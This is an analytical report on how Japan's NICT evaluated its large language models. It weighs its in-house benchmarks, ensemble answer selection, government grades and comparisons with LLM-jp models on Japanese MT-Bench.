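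NICT also found that at least one of the six models gave an acceptable answer to 93% of the questions. So at least one smaller model succeeded on about 57 of the roughly 82 questions that the 311B model failed. NICT then built a program to choose among the six answers automatically. It chose an acceptable answer 87.2% of the time and the most thorough one 52.8% of the time.

NICT sees these results as support for using several models together, the idea behind WISDOM-LLM. Some of the gain may come from having six attempts at each question. A fairer comparison would also give the 311B model six attempts, but NICT does not report one.

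### A larger test with a different winner

In FY2024 NICT built its own benchmark of 7,000 items, 1,000 for each of seven tasks. According to its self-assessment for that year, the tasks were answering questions with accompanying context, answering questions without it, small talk, generating hypotheses, arguing against a statement, agreeing with one, and summarising. People again marked the answers.

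The 234B model had the highest average accuracy, at 67.1%. This is lower than the previous year's 77%, but the tasks were different, so the drop does not mean that the models had become worse. The 234B model gave the best answer of the seven models (six in some tasks) 21.2% of the time. If the models had been equally good, each would have done so about 14% to 17% of the time.

With 7,000 items, the random choice of items should shift the average by only about a percentage point. However, NICT does not name the other models or give their scores, so the 234B model's lead may have been small or large. The other models probably included the 311B model, since NICT says the test covered the models it had built so far. If so, the 311B model scored lower than a model three-quarters of its size trained on about two and a half times as much text.

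NICT also tested a new program that chooses among the models' answers. Across five of the tasks, it raised accuracy by about 15% over the best single model for each task. This repeats the earlier finding that the models failed on different items, although the program again had several attempts at each item to choose from.

Both tests came before the 208B model, and NICT has not reported the result of its later evaluation of that model with WISDOM-LLM.

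### Why NICT wrote its own benchmark

NICT gives two reasons for not relying on existing tests. First, BERT-type models already score highly on common Japanese tests of language understanding, although they only label text. NICT's own BERT model had the world's best performance on one such benchmark, JGLUE, until 2022. Second, some tests use an existing language model to mark the answers, and NICT fears that this model would not give proper credit to answers better than its own.

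The first reason is sound, since a test that a labelling model can pass is a poor measure of writing ability. The second matters most for models that are better than the judge. NICT's base models probably weren't, since the best of them failed about a third of the items on NICT's own test. Human marking is still a sensible choice for open-ended answers, but it is slow and expensive, and other researchers cannot easily repeat it.

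A more serious limitation is that NICT compared only its own models, so a score of 67.1% could be close to what ChatGPT would have achieved on the same items or far below it. NICT could have found out without automatic marking by adding one well-known foreign model and hiding the models' names from the judges.

### What the government grades cover

Each year NICT grades its own work, an advisory council at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives its opinion, and the minister decides the final grade. The grades, from highest to lowest, are S, A, B, C and D. An S means "particularly outstanding" results (in translation) or the promise of exceptional ones. The reviewers consider scientific importance, value to society and progress towards practical use.

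NICT's language models are graded only as part of a field called universal communication, which also includes translation and the use of sensor data. The field received an S for FY2023, and the ministry cited the 311B model among the reasons in its review. The ministry also credited NICT with confirming that its models could answer questions, write creatively and debate with "a certain accuracy" (translated).

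NICT had used almost the same words in its self-assessment, so the ministry was repeating NICT's finding. The phrase also does not define a standard that a model could fail to meet. NICT's 358-question test provides some evidence for the claim about question answering, but the published evidence on debate is weaker.

In NICT's main example, a model defended the claim that hybrid cars would do more than electric ones to solve global warming, because power stations burn fossil fuels to make electricity. When the user objected that hybrids also emit a lot of carbon dioxide, the model switched to arguing for fewer cars. NICT presents this as debating like a person with specialist knowledge, but it could also be read as abandoning a position at the first objection.

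NICT recognised that a single model's replies might not be sound enough and began developing a system that collects replies from several models and selects the most suitable. The selector averaged 72% precision when choosing among six types of reply, including counterarguments.

The field had also received an S, the top grade, for FY2022. NICT began full-scale development of these models only in the last month of that fiscal year, so the field did not need large language models to earn the grade.

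For FY2024, the ministry's council proposed another S for the field but only an A for NICT as a whole, in a draft opinion dated 5 August 2025. Much of its case for the S concerns translation. NICT's VoiceTra translation app had about 12.4 million downloads, and 690 fire departments, or 95.8% of the total, had adopted a version for ambulance crews.

On language models, the council cites WISDOM-LLM, the 22.9-terabyte dataset, a newer model design and the construction of more than 60 models of up to 311 billion parameters. It gives no test scores for any of them and leaves out the 67.1% that NICT had reported. By contrast, it praises NICT's speech recognition by saying that it matched or beat leading systems such as OpenAI's Whisper.

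NICT gave its cybersecurity work an S for the same year, but the council lowered this to an A, partly because it doubted that the research led the world in originality. The council therefore makes its own judgement, and its S for universal communication is a real endorsement of the programme. But the programme could deserve that grade for its data, software and translation services even if its language models were mediocre.

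In the same draft, the council again proposes an S for the field, this time for the five-year plan that ended in March 2026. That grade includes FY2025 only as a forecast. The council wrote the draft while the 208B project was still under way, so the grade could not reflect the finished model's performance.

### Scores from comparable models

PFN's page for the latest 31B version of PLaMo-3-NICT gives no benchmark scores, so it does not help outsiders judge NICT's training text.

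Even a high score would be only indirect evidence that NICT's data is good. PFN trained the 120B parent model on 3 trillion tokens, an unknown share of them from NICT, then distilled it into the 31B model using 1.5 trillion. A good result could come from the English text, the program code, the model's design or the distillation. To measure NICT's contribution, PFN would need to train the same model with and without NICT's text and compare the two.

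A more useful comparison is the LLM-jp project's 172-billion-parameter model, which NII released in December 2024. It was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens and beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the benchmarks NII reported. It is only 4% smaller than NICT's 179B model but, by the earlier estimate, was trained on roughly 36 times as much text, a gap too large for differences between tokenizers to explain.

NII's result therefore shows what a model of about this size can do with enough training text, but it cannot replace a test of the 179B model. It is a better guide to NICT's 208B model, because that model and NII's were both trained on 11 or 12 tokens per parameter. The 208B model may well have performed about as well as NII's, but the quality of its data and fine-tuning could have made it better or worse.

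In 2026, newer and much smaller LLM-jp models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 7.54 and 7.82 on Japanese MT-Bench, compared with 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Another language model marks every answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average.

Japanese MT-Bench mainly measures how well a model follows instructions in a short exchange. It does not test whether a model is faithful to Japanese culture, which was NICT's aim for the 208B model. Automatic judges also tend to favour longer answers, and a quarter-point lead across 160 answers is modest. The scores do not show that an 8B model is better than GPT-4o in general. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is also well behind today's best models.

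These results show why "GPT-3 scale" is a poor description of quality. Torisawa's comparison of the 179B model with GPT-3 is accurate in parameter count, and he acknowledges that the model's training data was small. But an 8B model, less than a twentieth the size of either, is now competitive with a much later OpenAI model on a test of short conversations.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

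The strongest evidence that larger models perform better comes from comparisons where the training text stays the same. The FY2023 test showed this advantage across NICT's own models. Torisawa's demonstration also suggests that larger models do better, but it adds little evidence because it used only one prompt and the models were trained on different amounts of text.

Of NICT's earlier models, the 311B model got the best marks from Torisawa, but the 234B model scored best on the FY2024 benchmark. The benchmark deserves far more weight because it had 7,000 items covering seven kinds of task. Its result is also easy to explain, because the 234B model was trained on more text and, by the earlier estimate, with nearly twice as much computation.

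In August 2025 the council was still praising the 311B model for its size, although NICT had already reported that the 234B model was the most accurate. LLM-jp's scores also suggest that a smaller model with more training can do better, which fits NICT's benchmark better than the council's emphasis on size.

NICT could now compare its 208B model directly with other developers' models on Japanese MT-Bench. The test requires a model to follow instructions, which would have put NICT's earlier base models at a disadvantage, but NICT has fine-tuned the 208B model. It could run the test itself and publish the score without releasing the model.
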